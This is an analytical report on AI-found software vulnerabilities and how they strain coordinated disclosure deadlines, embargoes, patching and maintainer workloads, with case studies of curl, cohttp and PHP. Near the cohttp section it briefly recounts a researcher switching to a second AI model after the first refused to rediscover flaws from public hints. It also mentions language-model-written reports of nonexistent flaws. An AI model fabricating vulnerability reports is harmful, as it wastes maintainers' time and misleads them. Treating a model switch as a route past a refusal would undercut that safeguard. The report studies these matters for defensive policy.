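If AI were already exhausting the stock of flaws, equally thorough searches of the same code should be finding fewer of them. Microsoft's monthly totals don't yet show a sustained fall. WeLiveSecurity reports that the company's updates covered 169 CVEs in April 2026, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July. These totals include flaws in products other than Microsoft's own, which accounted for only 208 of the June flaws.

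A rise in discoveries doesn't refute depletion, because a faster search of a limited stock also begins with a surge. In November, *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a social media claim that 3% of all critical flaws ever recorded had been found in the previous month. A reader replied that these flaws had been there all along and that people were now closing them faster than ever. The claim is weakly sourced, but the disagreement is real. A count of discoveries is the same whether the stock is nearly empty or practically endless, and it doesn't measure how many fixes people have installed.

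Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET suggests in the WeLiveSecurity article that discoveries of flaws may peak and then decline. Human researchers could never have examined all the software written over the past 30 years, but AI might be able to. Developers can also use the same models to check new programs before releasing them. If both happen, new flaws would be found mainly when the models improve. Anscombe acknowledges that this may be "misplaced optimism".

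AISLE, the company whose system found the twelve OpenSSL flaws, expects no such peak soon. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* accepts that the number of flaws is finite but argues that current searches are nowhere near finding them all. Each better tool can find some flaws that earlier tools could not, and harder ones remain. A decade of automated testing has not found every flaw in OpenSSL, and brokers' prices for exploits have risen even as tools improved. AISLE sells a system for finding flaws, so it benefits if people believe there will always be more. Its OpenSSL example is still convincing, because few libraries have had so much attention.

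A more theoretical paper, *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023), discusses whether flaws could be dense in the mathematical sense, meaning that there is always another between any two. If so, fixing them one at a time would never remove them all. A real program has a finite amount of code, but it can still contain more flaws than people can fix while it is in use.

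The forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Any one tool eventually runs out of flaws it can find, as fuzzing did, and a defender who uses it first leaves little for an attacker with the same tool. A better model then starts the process again. Defenders gain in the long run if each round finds fewer serious flaws and developers stop adding new ones. Evidence from OpenBSD and Firefox up to 2020 supports this hope for a given set of methods, but the flaws found in 2026 show how quickly a new method can reverse the trend.

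### Devices that never receive the fix

All of these forecasts assume that people install the fixes. Rescorla saw slow patching as a major reason why published flaws do so much harm, and argued that wider automatic updating would make disclosure more attractive. Disclosure is much easier to justify for a modern browser that updates itself than for the systems he studied in 2004, but harder to justify for a security camera whose manufacturer has stopped issuing firmware. Some of the secret flaws in the RAND study were in products that no longer receive updates, and Ablon and Bogart call these flaws "immortal" because no vendor will ever remove them.

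Fixing the flaw in the original library does nothing for such a device, and many owners will not know that it contains the library.

In the earlier example, the 300 fixes reduced the attacker's usable flaws from 20 to 14, or to 5 if both sides were searching the same 400. On a device that contains all the flawed code and receives none of the fixes, the attacker keeps the original 20 and can also study the published ones, for a total of 314 known flaws in the first case and 305 in the second.

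## Coordinated disclosure and the evidence on deadlines

Whoever finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell and how long to wait before making it public. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately first and publishes it later. This suits a flaw in one company's program, but it is harder when a similarity search finds the same flaw in the products of dozens of companies, some of which may no longer exist.

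### From report to installation

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed flaw reports between finders and vendors since 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces the process after a find to repeatedly asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until there is nothing left to do and no one left to tell.

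Coordinated disclosure starts with a report that describes the flaw, names the affected versions and often includes an input that triggers it. The vendor then tries to confirm the flaw by reproducing it. If the finder can't reach the vendor or wants help, a coordinator can step in. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that the team first tries to verify the report on its own and turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or the staff have no time.

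Next the vendor develops and tests a fix. Until the fix is ready, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret, an arrangement called an embargo. This group can be fairly large. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team generally informs anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products turn out not to be vulnerable. It may also warn operators of critical infrastructure.

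The embargo ends with a public advisory that lists the affected versions, where to get the fix and what to do in the meantime. Owners then have to install the fix, which can take far longer than all the earlier steps, as it did with Heartbleed.

*Vulnerability disclosure* (ISO/IEC 29147:2018) is an international standard that gives vendors requirements and recommendations for receiving vulnerability reports and publishing information about fixes. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the work between those two steps. ISO says the disclosure standard applies to vendors who choose to practise disclosure, so it cannot help a finder whose reports a vendor ignores. ISO reviewed and confirmed the 2018 edition in 2024, so it is still current.

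### Secrecy, immediate publication and deadlines

In the early 1990s, CERT/CC generally kept a flaw secret until the vendor had a fix. Many system administrators complained that this let vendors leave reported flaws open for months or years. From 1993, anyone could publish the full details of a flaw immediately on the Bugtraq mailing list. On 9 October 2000, CERT/CC took a middle position and began publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000).

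Secrecy is easiest to defend when other people are unlikely to find the flaw and owners can't install a fix. The clearest example is a camera that will never get new firmware. Rescorla's inequality supports secrecy in such cases because publication reveals the flaw to attackers who might never have found it themselves. But secrecy also depends on every other finder keeping quiet. CERT/CC replies that people routinely publish flaws, often with working exploits, before vendors have had a fair chance to fix them. In its experience, finders who see no responsible way to publish often feel they must go public to force the vendor to act.

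The case for immediate publication is that attackers may already know about the flaw, while the people at risk do not. An owner who knows can switch off the affected feature or unplug the device. The administrators who rebuilt OpenSSL without heartbeat could have done so the day Google reported the flaw, if Google had also published its report. But attackers read the same announcement, and many flaws have no such easy workaround.

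A private report with a deadline gives the vendor time to prepare a fix and a reason to finish it in time. The deadline motivates the vendor only to the extent that the finder is willing to publish an unfixed flaw, and publishing one does real harm. Google's Project Zero (2019) listed only 10 deadline extensions among 2,103 cases.

### Current deadlines

CERT/CC still uses a 45-day disclosure deadline. It may publish sooner if someone is exploiting the flaw, and later if the fix requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. It considers 45 days tough for a large organisation to meet and argues that a shorter deadline would not realistically help.

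Project Zero has changed its rules more often. In a 2020 trial, it published every flaw 90 days after the report, even if the vendor had fixed it much earlier. In 2021 it replaced this with "90+30", which gave vendors up to 90 days to issue a fix and users another 30 days to install it before Project Zero published the details (Willis, 2021). If the vendor missed the deadline, Project Zero published immediately, unless a fix was due within a 14-day grace period.

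In July 2025, Project Zero made its next change, which concerned products that contain other companies' code. It began announcing, within about a week of each report, which vendor received it, which product it concerns and when the deadline expires. The announcements are meant to tell manufacturers who use the product that a fix is coming. A chip maker may finish a fix and pass it to phone manufacturers, who then take months to include it in an update. Willis (2025) calls this delay the upstream patch gap.

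Willis expected no benefit for attackers, because the announcement contains no technical details. That is probably less true now, because an attacker with a capable agent could use the product's name as a lead, like the one Big Sleep had for SQLite. The name would help less with a popular image library, since attackers already expect it to have flaws.

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero was returning to a fixed period. It now publishes 90 days after the report, whatever the vendor has done. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The effect depends on when the vendor issues its fix. The first two columns of this table use examples from Project Zero's superseded *90+30 policy*.

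| Day of fix | Published under 90+30 | Fixed 90 days | Fixed 60 days | Fixed 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | day 77 | day 90 | day 60 | day 30 |
| 83 | day 113 | day 90 | day 60 | day 30 |

For now, vendors that fix a flaw quickly get more time before publication than under the old rule, while those that take more than 60 days get less. From 2028, Project Zero would publish before either vendor in the table had a fix.

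Silvanovich gives two main reasons. Several people are now more likely to find the same flaw, so leaving a secret flaw unfixed is riskier. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details for another 30 days mostly creates a false sense of secrecy. The second reason fits the *CyberBinGym* results, but the agents there triggered far more flaws than they could exploit, so the 30 days may still have given some protection against less capable attackers.

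The vendors Project Zero consulted objected to an immediate cut. They said that publishing unfixed flaws would harm users while vendors were still improving their processes. They also warned that a strict deadline could make vendors handle Project Zero's reports before more serious ones from other people, and that vendors who could not meet it might stop trying. In response, Project Zero phased the change in. It refused to vary the deadline by severity, arguing that severity affects how much harm a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. This is doubtful, since attackers choose where to search and have more reason to look for serious flaws.

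Google makes an exception for flaws that attackers are already using, for which it considers seven days appropriate. Other finders are shortening their deadlines too. Anthropic, for example, is cutting its deadline from 90 days to 30 or 45 for flaws it reports from January 2027, according to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

The public tracker in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* gives some idea of how hard the new deadlines will be to meet. By 3 November 2026, vendors had fixed 57 of the flaws reported that year. The table shows the vendors and projects with at least four fixes.

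| Vendor or project | Flaws fixed | Days from report to fix |
|---|---|---|
| FreeType, a font library | 4 | 0–4 |
| Linux kernel | 5 | 7–31 |
| Oracle | 5 | 36 |
| Apple | 11 | 20–73 |
| Adobe | 9 | 26–83 |
| Samsung Mobile | 8 | 36–77 |
| Google | 6 | 12–95 |
| Imagination, a designer of graphics chips | 4 | 84–101 |

Counting only fixed flaws makes vendors look faster than they are, because the slowest cases are still open. Of the 74 reports from 2026 that were at least 60 days old, vendors had fixed 32 (43%) within 60 days. Of the 84 that were at least 30 days old, they had fixed 18 (21%) within 30 days. Six flaws were past their 90-day deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android software and Pixel phones.

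These vendors were working to a 90-day deadline, and some may be able to go faster. Eight of Apple's fixes are dated 26 October and five of Samsung Mobile's are dated 6 October, which suggests that many of the dates reflect scheduled updates rather than difficult repairs. More frequent updates could deliver those fixes considerably sooner. Imagination's customers, however, have to build its fixes into their own products, and a weekly schedule at Imagination would not speed up that step.

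The tracker also has a column for the first date a user's device was known to be protected. The entry is "unknown" for 46 of the 57 fixed flaws.

### A model of the best deadline

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu model the choice of a disclosure deadline in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). A public body sets the deadline, and the vendor then decides when to release a fix. Fixing a flaw faster costs the vendor more, but a slower fix exposes users to attacks for longer. The vendor bears only part of the users' losses, for example through lost sales, so without a deadline it tends to take longer than is best for the vendor and users combined.

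In simplified form, let $T$ be the deadline, $\tau$ the day of the fix, $C(\tau)$ the cost of fixing the flaw by then, and $L(\tau,T)$ the users' losses. If $\lambda$ is the share of those losses that the vendor feels, the vendor and the public body try to minimise different sums:

$$\text{vendor: } C(\tau) + \lambda L(\tau,T) \qquad\qquad \text{public body: } C(\tau) + L(\tau,T)$$

An example with invented numbers shows how a deadline can bring the two closer together. Suppose a fix by day $\tau$ costs $3600/\tau$ thousand dollars. Users lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret, because a few attackers may have found it, and $9,000 a day once it is public but unfixed. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses. The table ignores attacks after the fix and gives amounts in thousands of dollars.

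| Deadline | Day of fix | Vendor's cost | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| 90 days | 90 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| 60 days | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 30 days | 40 | 90 | 120 | 210 |
| Immediate publication | 40 | 90 | 360 | 450 |

With a deadline of 60 or 90 days, the vendor finishes exactly on time, because it has no reason to pay for a faster fix but wants to avoid the heavier losses after publication. A 30-day deadline is too expensive to meet, so the vendor lets it pass and finishes on day 40. Users are then exposed to public attacks for ten days and get the fix no sooner than they would with a 40-day deadline.

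Now suppose attackers have better tools, so a secret flaw costs users $4,000 a day instead of $1,000. The best deadline falls from 60 days to 40. A fix by day 30 would be better still, but no deadline can make this vendor deliver one. The example supports both Project Zero's argument that more rediscovery calls for shorter deadlines and CERT/CC's argument that vendors will miss a deadline that is too short. AI may make fixes cheaper, which would let vendors meet shorter deadlines.

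Arora, Telang and Xu also let patch quality vary, since a bad patch may put people off installing it. A longer deadline did not always produce a better patch. When some users can protect themselves with a workaround, publication does less damage, so the best deadline is shorter. But this may leave the other users worse off, for instance because the public body publishes sooner than it would if nobody had a workaround.

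A model of this kind shows how the best deadline depends on costs, but it can't determine whether that deadline is 30, 45 or 90 days, because nobody has measured the losses from secret attacks well enough. Those losses also differ from one product to another, so a single deadline for browsers and hospital equipment will be wrong for at least one of them.

### Evidence on vendors and attackers

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Telang, Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang tested whether vendors patch a flaw faster when it is public. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. Vendors patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than others.

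This is fairly good evidence that vendors respond to publication, but the flaws that became public early were not chosen at random. If people tended to publish flaws that were easy to fix, or that attackers were already using, vendors would have patched those faster anyway. The study also measured when patches came out, not when anyone installed them. Project Zero's experience also suggests that vendors respond to publication. Over seven years, one vendor's response time improved by 40%, and another began issuing security updates twice as often. Project Zero credits its deadlines, but it had no comparison group, and most large vendors took security more seriously over those years.

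Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used attacks recorded on decoy computers to study whether publishing a flaw also brings more attacks. Flaws that were both public and patched attracted more attacks on average than secret flaws or public ones without a patch. This is partly a matter of timing, because attacks jumped and then gradually declined when a patch was the first public sign of a flaw, but fell when a patch came out for a flaw that was already public.

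One would expect this jump if attackers learn from patches, and it is a reason not to assume that the danger ends when a fix is released. The low count for secret flaws may understate their use, because researchers can count only the attacks they recognise. An attacker who uses a secret flaw against a few chosen victims is unlikely to try it on a decoy.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws that finders published in full with flaws they disclosed in a limited way, such as through a coordinator. After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. The total volume of attacks did not change, according to a course summary from Temple University. The attacks came earlier, and the flaw stopped being useful to attackers sooner.

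An owner who patches within days would probably prefer limited disclosure, since it gives them time to act before the attacks arrive. The unchanged total number of attempts matters more to an owner who never patches. That total does not prove that full disclosure is harmless, because the same number of attempts does more damage if more of them reach unpatched machines.

Two of the same researchers had earlier studied vulnerability markets, in which a company pays the finder, tells the vendor and usually gives its own customers some protection until the fix arrives. Critics feared that these companies would leak the flaws they bought, perhaps through the protection itself, which an attacker could subscribe to and study. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, by Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, examined two years of security alerts and found that flaws disclosed through markets had a lower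 risk of exploitation, fewer exploitation attempts and a slower spread of attacks.

So any leaks were not bad enough to cancel the benefits, at least for the companies in the data. The result does not extend to brokers who sell exploits to governments, because their customers want the flaw to stay open. The flaws were also not assigned to markets at random, since buyers chose which ones to pay for, and these may have differed from the rest in ways that affected attackers' interest.

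All of this evidence comes from a time when writing an exploit required a skilled person. The finding that vendors react to pressure probably still holds, because their incentives have not changed much. The estimates of how quickly attacks spread are more likely to be out of date.

### One flaw in many products

*BugGraph* (Ji, Cui and Huang, 2020) describes a graph network that shows how many people the finder of a flaw may have to contact. It takes the source code of a flawed function, such as one in OpenSSL, and looks for copies in compiled programs. It first estimates which compiler, version and optimisation level the manufacturer used, then compiles the flawed function in the same way, because these settings change the compiled code so much. When Ji and colleagues compiled one version of OpenSSL at two optimisation levels, the control-flow graphs of 69% of its functions differed in size.

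BugGraph then compares the control-flow graphs with a network trained on sets of three functions: a reference, a similar one and a less similar one. Training pushes the first pair's similarity above that of the reference and the less similar function:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(\text{reference}, \text{similar}) > \mathrm{Sim}(\text{reference}, \text{less similar})$$

Gemini was trained only on whether two functions match. Training a system to rank functions by similarity instead should help it find copies that a manufacturer has edited, since these resemble the original but aren't identical. Ji and colleagues counted a search as successful if the right function ranked in the top five. BugGraph succeeded for 93% of identical copies, compared with 77% for Gemini. For copies with added, deleted or changed statements, BugGraph succeeded for 75%, compared with 51% for the best of the older systems.

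BugGraph identified 140 vulnerabilities in six commercial firmware images. This count measures how well the search worked. It doesn't show how many manufacturers heard about the flaws or how many owners received a fix. The same is true of the vulnerable images that Gemini found and the copies that Shi and colleagues' experts confirmed. To report any of these flaws, someone has to identify the product and its current firmware version, check whether the manufacturer has already fixed the flaw, and find a person at the company who will read the report.

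Disclosure takes more work when manufacturers have edited their copies of a library. OpenSSL's developers can fix their own version, but a manufacturer that has changed the affected function may not be able to apply that fix directly. Only the manufacturer can tell whether it can, so the finder has to contact every manufacturer as well as the library's developers.

Numbers soon become a problem for the embargo as well. Suppose the flaw is new, and each manufacturer has a 1% chance of leaking it before the fix is ready. With the 26 vendors in the collection that Gemini searched, the chance of at least one leak is

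$$1 - 0.99^{26} \approx 23\% ,$$

and with the 200 or so manufacturers in Guo and colleagues' collection it is about 87%. The 1% is invented, and leaks are not independent events, but an embargo that includes everyone affected may not last long. One that leaves out the smaller manufacturers protects the secret at the expense of their customers.

ISO considers coordination especially important when a flaw affects several vendors. The best-known large-scale attempt involved Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in several manufacturers' processors that let one program read another's data. Project Zero extended its deadline to 216 days so that chip makers, operating system developers and cloud companies could prepare together. The secret came out six days before the planned date in January 2018, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux kernel and began to work out why they had been made. Many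 companies had still kept the secret for about seven months. It probably helped that most of them were large and used to working with each other, whereas the makers of cheap cameras are not.

Most similarity searches look for flaws that are already public, so the sensitive information is which products still contain them. An embargo on Heartbleed itself, for example, would have been pointless in 2015. Publishing a list of affected products saves attackers a search, but they could run the same search themselves, and device owners usually have no other way to learn that their devices are vulnerable. A private report to each manufacturer with a fairly short deadline seems reasonable. The manufacturer doesn't have to invent a fix, but it still has to build and test new firmware.

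No deadline will produce a patch from a manufacturer that has closed or abandoned the product. In the model, publication then raises users' losses from $1,000 to $9,000 a day for as long as the devices stay in use. Secrecy looks better by that calculation, unless enough owners respond by unplugging the device or disconnecting it from the internet. A hospital with a list of its equipment might do this, but most people with an old camera at home probably won't. CERT/CC would in principle publish after 45 days even without a patch, though it can decide otherwise.

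Melissa Hathaway, a former US cybersecurity official, counts unsupported old systems among the growing risks from AI that finds flaws. She calls for governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to manage disclosure together, in an article whose abstract appears in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026). Governments can do some things about abandoned devices that a finder can't, such as asking internet providers to warn customers or paying for replacements in hospitals.

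### Legal duties to report

Disclosure was largely voluntary until recently, but the European Union and China have both made parts of it compulsory for manufacturers.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital elements sold in the EU, including routers and cameras. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

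These duties also apply to older products, but only for flaws that attackers are known to be using. If a similarity search finds a ten-year-old OpenSSL flaw in a camera and there is no sign of an attack, the manufacturer does not have to report it to the authorities. Outside researchers can report a flaw voluntarily.

The Act's other main duties begin on 11 December 2027 and may matter more for copied code. Manufacturers will have to handle flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. They will also have to keep a list of the main software components in each product, which could spare them a similarity search. If they find a flaw in someone else's component, they will have to tell its maintainers.

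China's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since 1 September 2021, go further. A manufacturer must report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the manufacturer releases a fix, and they may not pass undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's manufacturer. Project Zero's practice of publishing an unfixed flaw after 90 days would conflict with these rules, and it seems that a report from a researcher in China to CERT/CC would too.

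The duty can conflict with ordinary disclosure, as it did with Log4j, a widely used logging library. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a critical flaw in Log4j in November 2021 and told its developers privately, as coordinated disclosure recommends. In December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

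Under the two-day rule, a government learns of many flaws before a fix exists. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that some of the information the ministry collects reaches the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations abroad. It is much harder to establish which attacks, if any, began with one of these reports. Security researchers raised a similar worry about the European law, since a collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to anyone who broke into it. The EU's narrower duty reduces that risk, because it covers only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about.

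Neither law can make a company that has gone out of business repair its products. But if a manufacturer is about to close and will no longer be able to meet its obligations, the European Act requires it to tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users beforehand.

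## Disclosure when machines report flaws in bulk

Coordinated disclosure developed when people found flaws one at a time. An AI company can now find hundreds in a single run. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes an automated search of the Linux kernel that confirmed 948 flaws and generated patches for them at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a machine gain more control over it. OpenAI can run more searches by paying for more computing power. But the kernel's developers have to review the patches and everyone who runs Linux has to install them, and both groups have limited time.

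### How a backlog forms

Suppose a project receives six valid reports a week and can fix five. Its backlog grows by one flaw a week. In general, if $\lambda$ is the number of valid reports a week, $\mu$ the number of fixes the team can make and $B_0$ the backlog at the start, then as long as $\lambda$ is larger than $\mu$ the backlog after $t$ weeks is

$$B(t) = B_0 + (\lambda - \mu)\,t .$$

A team that starts with no backlog has 52 unfixed flaws after a year. If it fixes them in order, a report that arrives at that point waits about ten weeks. New reports begin to miss a 30-day deadline after about five months and a 90-day deadline after about 15 months.

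Long delays begin before reports outnumber fixes, because reports arrive in bursts and some flaws take much longer to fix than others. In the simplest textbook queue model, with random arrivals and widely varying repair times, the average time from report to fix is $1/(\mu-\lambda)$ weeks, and the share of flaws unfixed after $T$ weeks is $e^{-(\mu-\lambda)T}$. The table applies these formulas to a team that can fix five flaws a week.

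| Valid reports a week | Average time to fix | Unfixed after 90 days | Unfixed after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 week | almost none | 1% |
| 4.5 | 2 weeks | 0.2% | 12% |
| 4.9 | 10 weeks | 28% | 65% |
| 6 | keeps rising | eventually all | eventually all |

Going from 4 reports a week to 4.9 adds less than a quarter to the workload but makes the average wait ten times as long. A team with spare time would have little trouble meeting a 30-day deadline of the kind Project Zero and Anthropic are moving towards, but a team near capacity would miss it for most flaws. Real teams fix the most serious flaws first, so those wait less than the times in the table and minor ones wait longer.

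### The volume in 2026

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), citing The Register, reports that the number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025 and about 315 a day. Microsoft's July update contained 622 fixes, a record for its monthly updates. These totals are a poor measure of danger, because a trivial flaw counts as much as a critical one and the number of exploited flaws has grown much more slowly. But somebody has to read each entry and decide whether it matters, so the totals are more useful for estimating workload.

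Small projects have seen even sharper increases. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage, reports that the project received about 20 security disclosures in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). About three quarters of them contained something worth looking at. GitHub, which hosts the project, used to assign its CVE numbers in two or three days but now takes three to four weeks, so Craig-Wood releases fixes before the numbers arrive.

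Installing the fixes is the next bottleneck. CERT-EU puts a typical company's patching cycle at 30 to 60 days, because staff have to test each update and plan how to undo it if something breaks. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite a Wall Street Journal report suggesting that hurried patching caused them. The link is plausible but unproven, because large organisations also have outages in ordinary weeks and *Bugmageddon?* doesn't trace any of the five to a specific patch. Even a suspected link gives other companies a reason to test updates for longer.

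It is unclear whether the surge in reports will last. Hendrix and Faler list a report from 9 November that Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of the Linux kernel, saw signs that it had peaked. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had predicted that findings like the critical PHP flaws would "increase sharply in the coming months". OpenAI's forecast probably deserves more weight, because OpenAI also knows what its models have found but not yet reported, while Torvalds sees what reaches one project.

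### What happened to curl

The data-transfer program curl is the best-documented case, because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about it almost weekly. He estimates that its library, libcurl, is installed about thirty billion times, including in cars, printers and medical devices.

The curl project began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019. Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the programme led to 87 confirmed flaws and cost over $100,000. Then people began submitting reports, written by language models, of flaws that didn't exist. In 2025 Stenberg announced that he would ban anyone who sent such a report, and OSnews quotes his complaint that the project had not yet seen "a single valid security report done with AI help". He ended the payments on 31 January 2026, hoping to reduce the number of bad reports.

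Within about two months the problem had changed. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) writes that "high quality chaos" began around March. By May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post that Willison (2026) quotes. Most of the new reports were detailed and accurate, and Stenberg considers them a much harder problem than the worthless ones.

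This makes sense if the same people check reports and write fixes. Suppose $R$ reports arrive each week, each takes $c$ hours to check, a share $v$ of them need a fix, and a fix takes $f$ hours. The weekly work is

$$R\,(c + v f).$$

With seven reports a week, three hours per check and eight hours per fix, the team needs about 24 hours a week if 5% of the reports need a fix and 49 hours if half do. The hours are invented, but it is realistic to assume that half of curl's reports need a fix. Before November, about 43% of the year's vulnerability reports turned out to be ordinary bugs, which also need fixing, and others were real vulnerabilities.

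In July 2026 the curl maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, calls it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested, reviewed old contributions and improved the documentation, and no emergency came up. Paying customers kept their support during the pause, but no new ones signed up. Stenberg concludes from this that companies using curl weren't worried. They may instead have been unaware of the pause. He acknowledges that nobody knows yet whether attackers benefited. The pause also could not reduce the number of flaws in the code, and the release of 14 October fixed 22 of them, compared with nine in the previous release.

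One of the 22 was the first flaw in three years that the curl team rated as high severity. It was a memory error that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine under unusual conditions. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with OSS Scanner, the company's service for searching open-source projects. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours of receiving the report on 15 September and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The fix still came out 29 days after the report, so a well-organised project that treated one flaw as urgent would have met a 30-day deadline by only one day.

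In late October curl enrolled in OSS Scanner. On 5 November it received an automated email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The scanner had rated 44 of them as low severity and one as medium. Stenberg gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 identified something that needed fixing, but only five identified a vulnerability. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Many of the findings involve combinations of options that no real program is likely to use. When Stenberg wrote about them, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed, and he was wondering whether curl should stay in the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

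Bulk reports can still be worth handling. AISLE, whose system found the twelve OpenSSL flaws, has found 35 published curl vulnerabilities over the past year or so, more than any other group or person in the project's history. Its staff check the system's findings and have contributed several dozen changes to curl's code. Stenberg has only praise for the arrangement, which suggests that maintainers care more about the work done before a report is sent than about whether a machine found the flaw.

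### Why an embargo protects less

An embargo keeps a flaw from attackers only until they find it themselves. If other people find a flaw once a year on average, at random times, the chance that someone else finds it is about 22% during a 90-day embargo and about 8% during a 30-day one. If they find it once a month on average, the chances rise to 95% and 63%. Shortening an embargo therefore works best while rediscovery is fairly rare. Once many people run the same models over the same code, someone else is likely to find the flaw even within a month.

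Open-source maintainers discussed this in April 2026 on oss-security, a public mailing list. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Jeremy Stanley (2026), who coordinates flaw reports for several large projects, wrote that the processes for handling them were "bursting at the seams". He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily repeat a discovery made with a language model, and to stop using embargoes for such flaws. Willy Tarreau (2026), a Linux kernel developer, replied that he was increasingly treating such flaws as already public. Clemens Lang (2026) of Red Hat supported the idea with evidence that his company was receiving duplicate findings. A month later, Alan Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle pointed to similar views among the developers of the kernel and of three widely used programs for looking up internet addresses.

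Duplicate reports are good evidence that well-meaning finders discover the same flaws, but weaker evidence about attackers, who may search other software or give up sooner. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that attackers probably have the same trouble as defenders deciding which findings are real. CERT-EU disagrees, arguing that an attacker with one working exploit can ignore every other finding. CERT-EU's argument is better when the attacker doesn't care which flaw to use.

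A public fix can also end an embargo. A clear recent example is cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. According to the release announcement, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released*, Sapphire Livingstone discovered that a request could reach files outside the folder a server was meant to share, and helped to fix the problem. CIRCL's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) dates the report to 11 August, the proposed fix to 14 August and the corrected release to 20 August. The maintainers published the fix for discussion, as open-source projects usually do, so anyone could read it for six days before users could install the corrected release.

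Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain cohttp, wrote that his website began receiving requests of the kind that could exploit the flaw "within about ten minutes" of the fix becoming public. Discussion of a fix normally takes a few days, and he considers a release within a week or two reasonable. Willison, who quotes his account, describes the requests as attempts and mentions no successful break-in. Automated scanners send similar requests to websites all the time, so the timing is the main evidence that somebody was watching the project. Madhavapeddy's experiment is more convincing. He gave AI agents slight public hints about new flaws, and the agents could often find the flaws from these hints. One model, Claude Fable, refused the task, and he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

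An embargo can also fail because someone discloses the flaw early. In November a security company published details of a serious flaw about six hours before the agreed time, when the vendor had not yet released its patch. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) writes that his employer, Semgrep, had received advance notice and used it to prepare protection for its customers. He blames marketing departments that want to publish first, and argues that vendors will stop sharing information with companies they can't trust. Semgrep's use of the time is also evidence that advance notice still has value.

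### The PHP flaws and OpenAI's plan

The two critical flaws in PHP tested these disclosure practices on a large scale, because by some estimates more than 70% of websites use the language. After the security company Calif found one of them in August 2026, OpenAI and its partners spent about two months helping PHP's maintainers and preparing defences. They nearly kept the secret until the patches came out on 21 October. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls the work a model of cooperation in some ways, but writes that the process broke down "at the moment of truth". Many sites went offline as a precaution before the patches came out, and companies then rushed to install them.

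*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI based on this experience. The plan applies to critical flaws that affect many products at once.

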